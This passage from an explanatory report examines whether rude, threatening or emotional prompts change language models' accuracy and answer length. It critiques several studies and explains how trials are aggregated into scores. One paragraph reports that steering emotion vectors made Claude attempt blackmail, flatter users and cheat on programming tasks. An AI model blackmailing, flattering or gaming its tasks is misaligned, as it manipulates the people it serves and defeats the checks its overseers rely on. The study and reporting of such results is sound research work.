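A hostile conversation could also change how the model treats the user. In April 2026, several outlets reported that ChatGPT could become abusive itself, citing a study in the *Journal of Pragmatics*. The OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026) attributes the study to researchers at Lancaster University and mentions explicit threats as well as insults.

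Desmarais (2026) reports in Euronews that researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 the latest message in each of five disputes between people, which grew steadily more heated, and asked for the most plausible reply. As the arguments escalated, ChatGPT's replies became more hostile and eventually included insults and swearing. This result is less alarming because the researchers had asked for the most plausible reply to someone else's argument.

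In a bitter argument, the most plausible reply is often an insult, so the model was partly doing what the researchers had asked. The study shows that ChatGPT 4.0 could write abuse when continuing a quarrel between people. It is weak evidence that the same model would insult a user who swore at it while asking for help. The study also did not measure whether hostility made the model's answers to ordinary questions less accurate.

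If a model gave in to an angry user's false claim, that would be a more serious problem for reliability than swearing back. The agent tests don't show whether models give in, because neither the impatient customers in Shim et al. nor the hostile ones in Yang et al. were designed to insist on a false claim.

Studies of sycophancy test whether models give in to users' false claims, but the users in them can be polite. To isolate the effect of anger, researchers would need to have users make the same false claim calmly in some conversations and angrily in others, and compare how often the model gives up the right answer.

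### When abuse ends the conversation

Users can also lose access to the model. According to 葉, Anthropic announced a new usage policy for Claude on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. NEWStalk 870 quotes the policy as prohibiting "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

This is much narrower than a ban on rudeness, because the behaviour must be sustained and needless as well as abusive or cruel. One insult isn't sustained, and a user who swears while explaining a bug in some code is at least trying to get it fixed. NEWStalk 870 nevertheless tells readers that Anthropic is warning people not to swear and that violations will lead to a ban. The quoted phrase includes nothing about swearing or any particular penalty.

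Some Claude models can also end a conversation. Anthropic introduced this feature in its chat apps for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025. It is a last resort for extreme cases of persistent abuse, after attempts to redirect the user have failed. Once the model ends a conversation, the user can no longer write in it but can start a new one immediately.

Someone whose chat ends in the middle of a long task has to explain the problem again in a new one. As with refusals, tests of hostile conversations should count ended chats separately from wrong answers. The new policy can't have affected Searchable's results, because the company's data stop in September 2026, before the policy took effect.

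## Is hostility the cause, or something else in the wording?

Rude prompts usually differ from neutral ones in more than tone. Many also tell the model to hurry or leave out explanations, which could change an answer even if the user asked politely. These instructions seem to explain much of rudeness's apparent effect on answer length. The cause of the changes in accuracy is less clear, and no proposed mechanism has strong evidence behind it.

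### Seven tones, seven sets of instructions

In their July 2026 test, Kumar and Dobariya kept the seven prefixes similar in length, but the prefixes differ in what they request as well as in tone. The test used 570 MMLU questions and the same four models as the May test, with ten runs per tone. For every tone, the models received the same separate instruction to reason step by step and then state a letter. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

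| Tone | Request in the prefix | GPT-4o | ChatGPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | None about length or speed | 88.6 (291) | 86.3 (1,373) | 89.2 (928) | 86.8 (1,943) |
| Very polite | None about length or speed | 88.5 (286) | 86.3 (1,379) | 88.5 (895) | 86.5 (1,979) |
| Polite | Read the question "carefully" | 88.7 (277) | 86.2 (1,366) | 89.0 (939) | 87.7 (2,195) |
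| Neutral | Give "the single letter" | 87.8 (270) | 86.4 (1,216) | 90.1 (800) | 88.2 (1,222) |
| Rude | No "extra text", answer "immediately" | 89.0 (223) | 86.8 (1,199) | 87.6 (725) | 85.3 (1,652) |
| Very rude | No "useless commentary", answer "right now" | 88.2 (261) | 87.0 (1,278) | 87.7 (798) | 86.0 (1,822) |
| Threatening | Answer "instantly" | 88.7 (261) | 86.9 (1,234) | 88.6 (942) | 87.0 (1,605) |

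Accuracy varied by at most three points for any model, while answer length varied by up to 44.3%. Flash Lite had that largest difference in length, averaging 2,195 tokens after the polite prefix and 1,222 after the neutral one. Neither prefix is hostile, but Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the 44.3% figure in the November Fortune article, under the headline about being mean to ChatGPT.

The rude prefix forbids "any extra text", so a model that answers briefly may be following that instruction. The neutral prefix makes a similar request, beginning "Provide the single letter corresponding to the correct option" and telling the model to use its "parametric knowledge" (what it learned in training). The neutral answers therefore don't show how much the models would write without a request to be brief. Both prefixes also conflict with the instruction to reason step by step, so the test partly measures which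 instruction each model follows.

The answer lengths suggest that asking for a short answer matters. For all four models, the three prefixes that do so (neutral, rude and very rude) produced shorter answers than the three friendly prefixes. Hostility can't explain this, because the neutral prefix isn't hostile. This test can't rule out that friendly wording also makes answers longer.

The neutral prefix and the two insulting ones make roughly the same request for brevity, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the insults. Relative to the neutral prefix, the rude prefix shortened answers by 17% for GPT-4o, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% for ChatGPT-5-nano, but lengthened them by 35% for Flash Lite. The very rude prefix made little difference to the first three models and lengthened Flash Lite's answers by 49%. Insults had no consistent effect on length when both prompts asked for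 brevity.

Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "rude, threatening language expressing urgency" leads to shorter responses, while polite and flattering language leads to longer ones. The July results mostly fit this, although Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest answers in response to threats. But Kumar's description combines hostility with urgency, and a polite user can also be in a hurry. Politeness doesn't always lengthen answers, either. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) estimated that a polite prompt shortened them by about 14 tokens.

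A few extremely long answers may also distort the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ten polite runs fall into three groups, averaging about 845, 947 and 1,063 tokens per answer, while its ten neutral runs differ by only 20 tokens. The gap of about 110 tokens between neighboring groups amounts to about 63,000 tokens over 570 questions, probably because one answer ran on for tens of thousands of tokens in some runs but not in others. If so, one or two questions could account for most of this model's 139-token gap between polite and neutral prompts. The median length would be a better measure because a few huge answers barely affect it.

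### Mistakes after the rude prefix

The largest difference in accuracy was for Flash Lite, which got 17 fewer questions right after the rude prefix than after the neutral one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it answered correctly only after the neutral prefix, so it must have answered eight correctly only after the rude one. A set of 33 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 0.5% of the time. The drop is therefore probably real for these two prefixes, whatever caused it.

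Kumar and Dobariya read the 25 wrong answers and attributed about 20 of them to shortcuts in reasoning. In one question, the model had to find the angle at which a cannon on a moving truck would fire a ball farthest. After the rude prefix, it treated the truck's speed as irrelevant and gave the textbook answer of 45°, using 435 tokens. After the neutral prefix, it calculated the distance for different angles and correctly chose 49°, using 10,358 tokens.

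Another question is about the shape of a molecule. With both prefixes, the model first concluded, wrongly, that the molecule was flat. It stopped there after the rude prefix, but after the neutral one it rechecked its reasoning and corrected the mistake. An order to leave out extra text could easily have this effect, since a second check looks like extra text.

One of the 25 is arguably not a mistake. The question consists of the words "Cultural homogenization" and four options such as "1,3,4", without the numbered statements the options refer to. After the rude prefix, the model replied that it could not determine the answer. After the neutral prefix, its output identified the same problem, but then made up plausible statements and chose the option in the answer key. That guess was marked correct, but most users would be better off hearing that part of the question is missing.

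These examples suggest that the rude prefix rushed the model, but its answers were longer on average after the rude prefix than after the neutral one. Kumar and Dobariya describe only the cases in which the rude prefix did worse. The model might have taken similar shortcuts after the neutral prefix in the eight cases where that prefix did worse.

### Why the effect of threats disappeared

In May, ChatGPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower under threats than in the neutral condition, but in July it scored slightly higher. Over the same period, Flash Lite's loss under threats shrank from 6.7 points to 1.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from a 1.3-point gain to a 1.6-point loss.

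The two tests differed in several ways. The table's May settings for answers and temperature come from Dobariya and Kumar's description of their 50-question test. They appear to have used the same settings for the 570 questions.

| | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral condition | No prefix | A prefix asking for a single letter |
| Threats | Several, some promising death or including insults | One, warning that the model's environment "will be wiped" |
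| Answer | One letter, no explanation | Step-by-step reasoning, then a letter |
| Temperature | Default | 0, except for ChatGPT-5-nano |
| Gemini's hidden reasoning | Default setting | Switched off |

Some of these changes could not have affected ChatGPT-5-nano. It ran at its default temperature both times, and the reasoning setting applied only to the Gemini models. The new neutral prefix can't be the main reason either, because it affects only the neutral score. That score rose by 4 points, while the score under threat rose by almost 16.

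The milder threat and the step-by-step reasoning are the main remaining possible explanations. An update to the model or a change in how the program read the model's answers could also have contributed. If ChatGPT-5-nano refused to answer some of the prompts containing death threats in May, a vaguer warning about its "environment" might not have led it to refuse.

Reasoning could help because it adds hundreds of tokens about the problem, which could outweigh the threat in the prompt. If the model must give a letter immediately, its scores for A, B, C and D depend directly on the prompt. Scores on neutral prompts also rose with reasoning (Flash Lite's went from 70.9% to 88.2%), which suggests that it helped in general.

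The published results can't show which change mattered. A researcher could find out by giving ChatGPT-5-nano the May threats and the July threat, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. If the May threats still lowered its score when it reasoned, the July threat was probably too mild to have that effect.

### Separating tone from instructions

The same approach can separate hostility from a request for brevity. It needs four versions of each prompt, with everything else unchanged:

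| | No request for brevity | Request for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "Here is the next question." | "Here is the next question. Give only the answer." |
| Hostile | "Here is the next question, you useless machine." | "Here is the next question, you useless machine. Give only the answer." |

The calm version without a request for brevity is the baseline. Adding only the request or only the insult shows the separate effects of brevity and hostility. The version with both shows whether an insult changes how the model responds to the request, for instance by making it comply more strictly.

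Suppose answers average 300 tokens when the prompt is calm and has no request, and 175 when it is hostile and has one. A study that tested only those two versions would report that rudeness shortens answers by 42%. But if the calm request alone brings the average down to 180 tokens and the insult alone to 290, nearly all of the reduction comes from the request. Researchers could compare accuracy in the same way. Ideally, they would write several prompts for each of the four versions so that the result didn't depend on one phrase.

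The July prefixes cover only three of the four combinations of tone (calm or hostile) and brevity request (present or absent). The friendly prefixes are calm and don't ask for brevity, the neutral one is calm but does ask for it, and the rude and very rude ones are hostile and ask for it too. No prefix is hostile without also pressing for a short or fast answer. The threat comes closest, but it demands an instant answer. The polite and rude prefixes therefore differ in both tone and whether they ask for brevity.

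*Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (Bennett, 2026) reports a test by Arize, which sells software for testing AI applications. The test compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models, measuring accuracy, token use and behaviour. Much of the apparent saving from rude prompts disappeared once Bennett separated tone from instructions to keep answers short. This supports the same explanation for the July lengths, although the finding concerns the cost of answers, not their accuracy.

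Academic studies have covered parts of this design. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary prompts with non-hostile ones that ask for a brief solution or only the answer. It tests whether long answers themselves cause mistakes, so brevity needn't always be harmful. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) combined polite prefixes with three wordings of the instructions. Politeness changed average accuracy by −0.25, −0.15 and +0.20 points, depending on the wording. All three effects are tiny, and none of the prompts was hostile.

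Prompt length is a less likely cause. Chong suggested that rude prompts work better partly because they are short and direct. But in the 2025 test, the prefixes beginning "You poor creature" and "Would you be so kind" both have 11 words. Neutral prompts, which had no prefix, were the shortest but scored below the very rude ones.

### Emotional wording inside the question

The best evidence that emotion can lower accuracy by itself comes from mathematics and science problems. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 problems to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. In one original problem, Elvis drives at 18 mph, west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, and the model must work out how far he is from home. The disgusted version calls the 5 hours "disgusting" and the speed "measly", but the numbers and the answer stay the same. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model,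 got the original right (54 miles) but answered the disgusted version with 234 miles, the total distance driven.

The researchers used an automatic check, a judge model and human reviewers to find rewrites that had changed the mathematics, and replaced them. They also wrote calm paraphrases about as long as the emotional versions. Yang and colleagues' test of hostile requests to agents lacked this control.

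Emotional wording lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points for most combinations of model and test. Calm paraphrases changed it by about one point on average, in no consistent direction. Old-fashioned and bureaucratic rewrites didn't lower accuracy either, so unusual language alone doesn't explain the drop. Disgust lowered scores by an average of 6.4 points and fear by 5.2, compared with 2.6 for anger and 1.9 for joy.

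The evidence is weaker for the strongest models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on the originals and 95.8% on the emotional versions. When Dokme and colleagues converted the emotional versions back to neutral language, it still scored 95.8%, so its small loss may come from the rewriting rather than the emotion. On the other two tests, GPT-5.4 lost a point or less on the emotional versions and regained most or all of that on the neutral ones.

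The emotion in these problems is also mixed in with the facts and isn't aimed at the model. An insult in a prefix leaves the question intact, so it may be easier for a model to ignore. Telling the model to ignore emotional language doesn't reliably help. In a test on eight models, it helped two, made no difference to one and made the loss worse for five.

### Possible mechanisms

Models may respond to rudeness because of patterns in human writing. In online arguments, for example, people often answer an insult with a curt or defensive reply, and a model that learns to predict text will learn that pattern too. Kumar and Dobariya link the effect to the later training that uses people's ratings, which they describe as exposing models to vast amounts of human dialogue. That description better fits the earlier training on human text.

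Insults barely affected Llama 2's base model in Yin and colleagues' 2024 test. If human text alone were responsible, they should have had a strong effect on that model too, so the later training probably mattered more, at least for Llama 2.

Another, more technical theory is that polite words shift the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each token influences the others. According to Mehta and colleagues, the experiments behind this theory used a single 2019 model with 82 million parameters. Results from such a small, old model may not apply to modern assistants.

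Work on emotions inside models gives the idea of learned associations some support. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. The researchers had Claude write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded this activity as it processed them. For each emotion *e*, they then calculated

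*v*ₑ = (average activity for stories about *e*) − (average activity over all emotions)

The result, called an emotion vector, represents what is distinctive about that emotion. Adding it to the model's internal activations strengthens the emotion's influence. In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs of activities. Strengthening the "hostile" vector while Claude processed an activity's description lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. By the usual Elo formula, if Claude had been choosing the activity half the time, it would now choose it about 15% of the time.

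Emotion vectors also influenced how often Claude attempted blackmail or flattered users, and in the same study, strengthening the "desperate" vector led it to cheat on programming tasks. None of these results concerns accuracy on ordinary questions. To connect them with rude prompts, a researcher would have to show that an insult activates one of these vectors and lowers accuracy, and that suppressing the vector restores accuracy.

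Similar experiments on small models show why direct changes are hard to interpret. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening emotion vectors changed the text generated by models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. It also produced stray Chinese words in Qwen models. If accuracy fell after such a change, the cause could be general disruption rather than the emotion.

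Dokme and colleagues measured accuracy and internal activity. In four small models, emotionally worded problems shifted final-layer activity three to four times as far from that of the original problems as versions converted back to neutral language did. Disgust and fear shifted it the most and lowered accuracy the most. This is a correlation, so the shift may accompany the mistakes without causing them.

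Dobariya and Kumar suggest that pressure can make a model reason more. In their account, the model assesses a prompt's difficulty and tone, then enters a mode such as fast answering, deep thinking or safety checking. They use this to explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did best under threats in May. The gain disappeared in July with hidden reasoning switched off, which fits their explanation. But the model still wrote its longest answers under threat in July, and these were less accurate than its neutral ones, so more text evidently doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

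Dobariya and Kumar call these modes "speculative", and their evidence is weak. They report that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones, but server load can also affect response times. They also note that Gemini 2.5 sends each token to selected parts of its network, called experts. Choosing which experts process a token is different from setting how long the model reasons, so this design doesn't show that tone controls effort.

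The account is also hard to disprove because it allows hostility to trigger deep thinking in one model and safety checks in another. In July, neutral prompts scored highest for both Gemini models, which is evidence against one of the account's more specific claims, Dobariya and Kumar's "Neutrality Tax". They proposed that plain prompts lose accuracy because the model applies too little effort.

Safety training is a more plausible cause of large drops, because it may lead a model to refuse when threatened, as Llama 2 did in 2024. For ChatGPT-5-nano this remains a guess, and safety training against threats can't explain why flattery also lowered its score in May.

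Some drops in accuracy may have nothing to do with ability, as when the Gemini models replied to the Wharton email instead of the question. Researchers could check for such failures by labeling every answer under each tone as correct, wrong, refused or unreadable.

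## How do repeated trials become category and composite scores?

Researchers average the labelled answers over the trials of each prompt, then over the prompts in each category to get a category score, and then over the categories to get a composite score. Their choices in this process can double or erase a reported loss. Averages also miss changes in consistency, and a category with only a few prompts can show large differences by chance.

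### From trials to a category score

Take an invented test of insults with 20 prompts on general knowledge, 10 on law and 5 on coding. Each prompt has a neutral and a hostile version, and the model answers each version ten times. A correct trial scores 1 and any other trial scores 0. A prompt's score in one tone is the average of its trials:

*s* = (number of correct trials) / (number of trials)

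The category score is the average over the category's *n* prompts:

*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The degradation in that category is the difference between the two tones:

*D* = *C*(neutral) − *C*(hostile)

The table shows the calculation for the five coding prompts.

| Coding prompt | Neutral: correct of 10 | Hostile: correct of 10 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
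| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 80% | 70% | 10 |

Subtracting first and then averaging gives the same 10 points. Cai and colleagues use this order, which keeps the comparison paired and shows which prompts caused the loss.

Running each prompt ten times makes its score more precise, but five prompts still count as five observations, not 50. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends averaging the trials of each question before estimating the uncertainty, because answers to the same question are not independent.

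Test programs handle repeated trials differently by default. Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), averages the trials unless the researcher chooses another rule, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used program, keeps only the first trial's score by default, even if the researcher ran ten, according to its *scoring and metrics*.

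### Combining the categories

The composite loss is a weighted average of the losses in the categories:

composite loss = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + *w*₃*D*₃

The weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose the model loses nothing on general knowledge, 2 points on law and 10 on coding.

| Category | Prompts | Loss | Weight by prompts | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 20 | 0 | 20/35 | 1/3 |
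| Law | 10 | 2 | 10/35 | 1/3 |
| Coding | 5 | 10 | 5/35 | 1/3 |
| Composite loss | | | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The same answers give a loss of 2.0 points if every prompt counts equally and 4.0 if every category counts equally. Inspect calculates its overall score across all prompts by default, but a setting changes it to the mean of the category scores.

Weighting by prompts is right when the mix of prompts matches the mix of work. If the researcher drew the 35 prompts at random from a company's chat records, coding is about a seventh of what employees ask, and 2.0 points is the loss to expect overall. Equal weighting is better when the category sizes are incidental, for example because general-knowledge questions were easier to find, and the aim is to describe three abilities of equal interest. It also gives prompts in the smallest category the most influence, so here one coding prompt counts as much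 as four general-knowledge prompts.

Neither weighting suits a particular user well. A programmer who spends 80% of their prompts on coding and 10% on each of the other two categories would lose 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 points. Readers can do this calculation only if a study publishes its category scores, not just the composite.

A composite can also hide opposite effects. Suppose insults raised the average score on ten law prompts by 5 points and lowered the average on five coding prompts by 10. If every prompt had equal weight, these changes would cancel and the composite loss would be zero. A programmer who saw only the composite would conclude that tone didn't matter, despite the 10-point drop in coding.

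### What an average leaves out

Some ways of combining trials reveal differences in consistency that an average hides. Model A always gets the same 80% of prompts right and the other 20% wrong. Model B gets every prompt right 80% of the time. The table shows their scores under four rules for combining five trials.

| Rule for five trials | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 80% |
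| At least one correct | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Most correct | 80% | 94% |
| All correct | 80% | 33% |

Model B's last figure is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Model B is therefore a much worse choice for an unattended program that must be right every time.

If a model behaved like A after neutral prompts and like B after insults, its average score would stay the same, but its score under the all-correct rule would fall by 47 points. Most tone studies publish only averages, so their readers couldn't see such a drop.

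All-correct scores magnify small losses. If an insult lowers the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 90% on every prompt, average accuracy falls by 5 points, but the all-correct score over five trials falls by 18 points, from 77% to 59%.

When a study has more trials than the rule requires, it can use all of them. If a model got *c* of its *n* trials right on a prompt, the estimated chance that *k* trials would all be correct is

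(ways to choose *k* of the *c* correct trials) / (ways to choose *k* of all *n* trials)

With 8 correct trials out of 10 and *k* = 5, the formula gives 56/252, or 22%. Raising 8/10 to the fifth power gives 33%, but this shortcut overestimates on average when there are few trials. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, uses the formula but notes that the result predicts fresh attempts only if attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same.

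Recent tests of agents show how far the two kinds of score can differ for frontier models, although none of these tests varied the tone. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models eight attempts at each of 45 auditing tasks. The best model passed 69.17% of its attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on only 20 of the 45 tasks (44.44%). If it had had a 69% chance of passing each attempt on every task, it would have passed all eight on about 5% of the tasks. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which makes it more like Model A than Model B.

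Rankings can also change depending on how repeated trials are combined. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success (58.31%) but second when all 20 attempts had to succeed (46.89%). Kimi K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time.

Temperature affects these scores even when the model stays the same. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 varies evenly between one-third and 1. Its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 the model always gives the more likely answer, so it always gets three-quarters of the questions right and the rest wrong. The average rises to 75%, and the five-trial all-correct score rises from 25% to 75%. Consistency scores from studies run at different temperatures therefore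 can't be compared.

### One hundred trials of "Please" and "I order you"

In their first prompting report, Meincke and colleagues tested both tone and consistency. They gave the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were already behind the best models at the time, with 100 trials per prompt at temperature 0. The polite prompt began "Please answer the following question" and the commanding one began "I order you to answer the following question." An order is blunt but not insulting, so the results can't show how abuse would affect the models' answers.

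They counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 100 trials, in at least 90, and in at least 51. They recommend the 100 threshold for work that tolerates no errors, 90 where human-level error rates are acceptable, and 51 for users who ask repeatedly and take the majority answer. With the baseline prompt, which opens with "What is the correct answer to this question", GPT-4o passed about 30%, 36% and 47% of the questions at these three thresholds. Even at temperature 0, it answered roughly one question in six correctly in most trials but not all.

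Meincke and colleagues conclude that at the strictest threshold neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they set at 25%. This is a harsh baseline, because someone who guessed afresh each time would practically never get a question right 100 times in a row and would score close to zero. The 25% figure fits only a guesser who picks one letter per question and sticks to it.

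The table shows the polite score minus the commanding score, so a positive number means that the command did worse.

| Threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 correct | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| At least 90 correct | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| At least 51 correct | −4.0 | 6.6 |

Only the 6.6-point difference, equal to 13 questions, is statistically significant. At the same threshold, GPT-4o did better by eight questions with the command. The differences implied by another table in the paper are up to two points away from these, which is too little to change the conclusion that neither tone is reliably better. Whether a command seems to help depends on the model and the threshold.

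The choice of threshold can greatly affect how a prompt compares with the baseline. With the command, GPT-4o mini scored 1.0 point below the baseline when at least 51 of 100 trials had to be correct, but 13.1 points below it when all 100 did. With the polite prompt, it scored slightly above the baseline at the lower threshold and 14.6 points below it at the higher one. Both prompts made the model less consistent without making its majority answers much worse.

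Tone can't explain that loss, because "please" and "I order you" had the same effect. According to the paper, these two prompts differ from the baseline only in their opening sentence. But their strict scores are within 1.5 points of those for a prompt that omits the baseline's instruction on how to format the answer, so they may have omitted it too.

Accuracy on single questions changed far more than the total scores. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often on one question after "please", and 63 points more often on another after "I order you". With 100 trials per prompt, two equally good prompts would rarely differ by more than about 20 points on any question, so the largest swings are almost certainly real. Meincke and colleagues also found large swings in their later test of threats and tips, but chance could explain more of them because that test had only 25 trials per prompt.

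The paper lists the ten questions with the largest differences in each direction. The gains from politeness add up to 315 points and the losses to 399. Averaged over all 198 questions, these 20 differences produce a net effect of 0.4 points in favour of the command. The total alone therefore hides large changes on individual questions, and publishing only a few striking questions could make either tone seem to have a large advantage.

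Politeness itself probably didn't cause the swings. Each tone had a single wording, and any change of wording can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Temperature 0 exaggerates this effect, so a wording that raises the chance of a correct answer from 45% to 55% at temperature 1 could turn a nearly always wrong answer into a nearly always right one. To separate tone from wording, a researcher could try ten polite and ten commanding sentences on the questions whose results changed most. If politeness mattered, most of the polite sentences would shift the results on a given question in the same direction.

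### Pooling subjects into domains

Cai and colleagues tested three inexpensive models in six subjects and found that the "You poor creature" prefix lowered scores by small, uneven amounts. They also pooled the subjects into two domains. The table shows the drop in scores from neutral to very rude prompts, in percentage points.

| Domain | Questions | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
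|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences (anatomy, astronomy, biology) | 431 | 1.38 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Humanities (history, philosophy, law) | 1,015 | 1.08 | −0.46 | 1.94 |

Of these totals, only Llama's support Cai and colleagues' claim that the effect is stronger in the humanities. GPT-4o mini and Gemini both lost more in the sciences, though neither loss is significant.

The published figures match a weighting by question. For GPT-4o mini in the humanities, the calculation is

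(204 × 0.65 + 311 × 3.11 + 500 × 0) / 1,015 = 1.08

Law makes up almost half of the questions, and the model lost nothing there, so the philosophy loss shrinks to a third of its size in the humanities score. Cai and colleagues used only 500 of the 1,534 law questions to save computing costs. If they had used them all and the model had still lost nothing on law, the humanities loss would have been 0.54 points, half of what it was with the smaller sample.

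Weighting the three subjects equally would change each humanities figure by less than a quarter of a point. Across all six subjects, however, the choice of weighting changes the sign of Gemini's result. Rudeness raised its score by 0.07 points if every question counts equally and lowered it by 0.23 if every subject does. Both figures are close enough to zero that they are best read as no detectable effect.

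Cai and colleagues also write that tone effects shrink and mostly lose significance after pooling. The shrinking is unavoidable, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. But the share of comparisons that were significant rose from 7% within subjects (four of 54) to 17% within domains (three of 18).

Pooling subjects weakens an effect confined to one of them, as with GPT-4o mini in philosophy, and makes an effect shared by several easier to detect. Llama lost points in both philosophy and law, and the confidence interval for its humanities loss (0.74 to 3.14) is narrower than the interval for either subject. In the sciences, GPT-4o mini scored 1.39 points higher with very polite prompts than with very rude ones, a difference that was significant for the category but not for any single subject. However, the confidence interval for that difference begins at only 0.09, before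 any correction for the number of comparisons.

### Why the best and worst tones look so far apart

In May 2026, Dobariya and Kumar reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash was sensitive to tone in 39 of the 57 MMLU subjects, although its overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 points across the seven tones. They measured sensitivity as the gap in accuracy between a subject's best and worst tones. The most sensitive subjects were professional law, formal logic, and high-school physics, macroeconomics and mathematics, with gaps of 18 to 23 points.

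The gap between the best and worst of seven measured scores is too large on average, even when tone makes no difference, because the best score usually has a lucky error and the worst an unlucky one. Averaging over many subjects doesn't remove this bias, since the gap can't be negative. Chance errors do cancel over many subjects when the two tones are chosen in advance, because the difference between them can be positive or negative.

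The size of the bias depends on the standard error, the typical chance error in a score, and on the number of tones. If all the tones are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the expected gap is

| Number of tones | Expected gap in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 8.1 |

A standard error of 3 points is realistic for a small subject. Ten questions with ten runs each give 100 answers per tone, and if each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. It would be lower if the model nearly always repeated its answer to each question. If every answer had a 50% chance of being correct, the standard error would rise to 5 points and the expected gap to about 13.5 points.

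Gaps of 18 to 23 points are larger than that, but they are also the largest of 57 gaps. With a standard error of 3 points, the largest would be about 15 points even if tone had no effect. Chance in the model's answers could therefore account for much of these gaps, though probably not all. However, Dobariya and Kumar corrected their count of 39 subjects for the number of subjects tested, so it is unlikely that most of the 39 are due to chance.

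The more serious problem is that each subject has only ten questions. Each question is worth 10 points, so a 20-point gap means the model got about two more questions right with its best tone than with its worst. That change may be repeatable for those two questions and still not hold for law or physics in general. A 61-point swing on a single question, like GPT-4o's, would shift the score for a ten-question subject by about 6 points and the score on the 198-question Wharton test by about 0.3. Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge that ten questions give weak statistical power.

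The small overall variation fits this explanation. If different tones happen to suit different questions, scores within each subject will differ widely between tones, but no tone will be consistently better across subjects, and the overall score will hardly change. The same pattern would appear if one tone really did work better in law and another in physics. Only testing more questions per subject could distinguish the two explanations.

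Researchers can avoid the bias by naming the comparison in advance, such as neutral against threatening. If they want to find the best and worst tones, they can pick them using half of the questions and measure the gap on the other half, so the luck that influenced the choice doesn't carry over. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models, corrects for every pairwise comparison (21 for seven tones), including those a researcher might not have reported. The same bias inflates the five-tone ranges that Mehta and colleagues used to call Llama the most tone-sensitive model.

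### Refusals, unreadable answers and different scales

So far, every trial has been either right or wrong, but a model can also refuse to answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 neutral prompts correctly and 20 wrongly. After insults, it gets 72 right and 18 wrong, and refuses 10. If the researcher counts refusals as failures, the hostile score is 72% and the degradation is 8 percentage points. If the researcher leaves them out, the score is 72 out of 90, or 80%, and the degradation is zero.

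Both results are correct. For a user who needs an answer, the score drops 8 points, but the model is as accurate as before when it does answer. Publishing the number of refusals for each tone lets readers calculate both figures.

Inspect counts refusals and empty answers as 0 by default and keeps them in the total, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. If its program can't read an answer, it marks the answer incorrect. Averaging the trials removes the label that distinguishes refusals from wrong answers, so researchers who want to count refusals have to save the unaveraged results.

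A judge model's failures are different because they don't show whether the answer was correct. If Inspect can't read the judge's verdict, it leaves the trial out. A prompt with one correct trial and one missing verdict therefore scores 100% and counts as fully scored. This does little harm if the judge fails equally often in both tones. But a judge that sees the insult might refuse to grade some of the hostile exchanges, and the ones it does grade might not be typical. The number of missing verdicts in each tone would show whether this is a risk.

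Another problem with composites of several quality ratings is that the ratings use different scales. Suppose insults lower a model's coding accuracy from 80% to 75% and raise a judge's rating for conciseness from 6 to 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The average of the raw numbers is 43 for neutral prompts and 41 for hostile ones, because accuracy has larger numbers and dominates the average.

The usual remedy is to put every rating on a scale from 0 to 100:

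rescaled rating = 100 × (rating − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The conciseness ratings become 55.6 and 66.7, and the composite now rises from 67.8 to 70.8. Rescaling has reversed the result, and neither version of the composite shows that the code got worse while the replies got shorter. For measures such as sycophancy, where a high score is bad, the researcher also has to subtract the rescaled rating from 100 before averaging.

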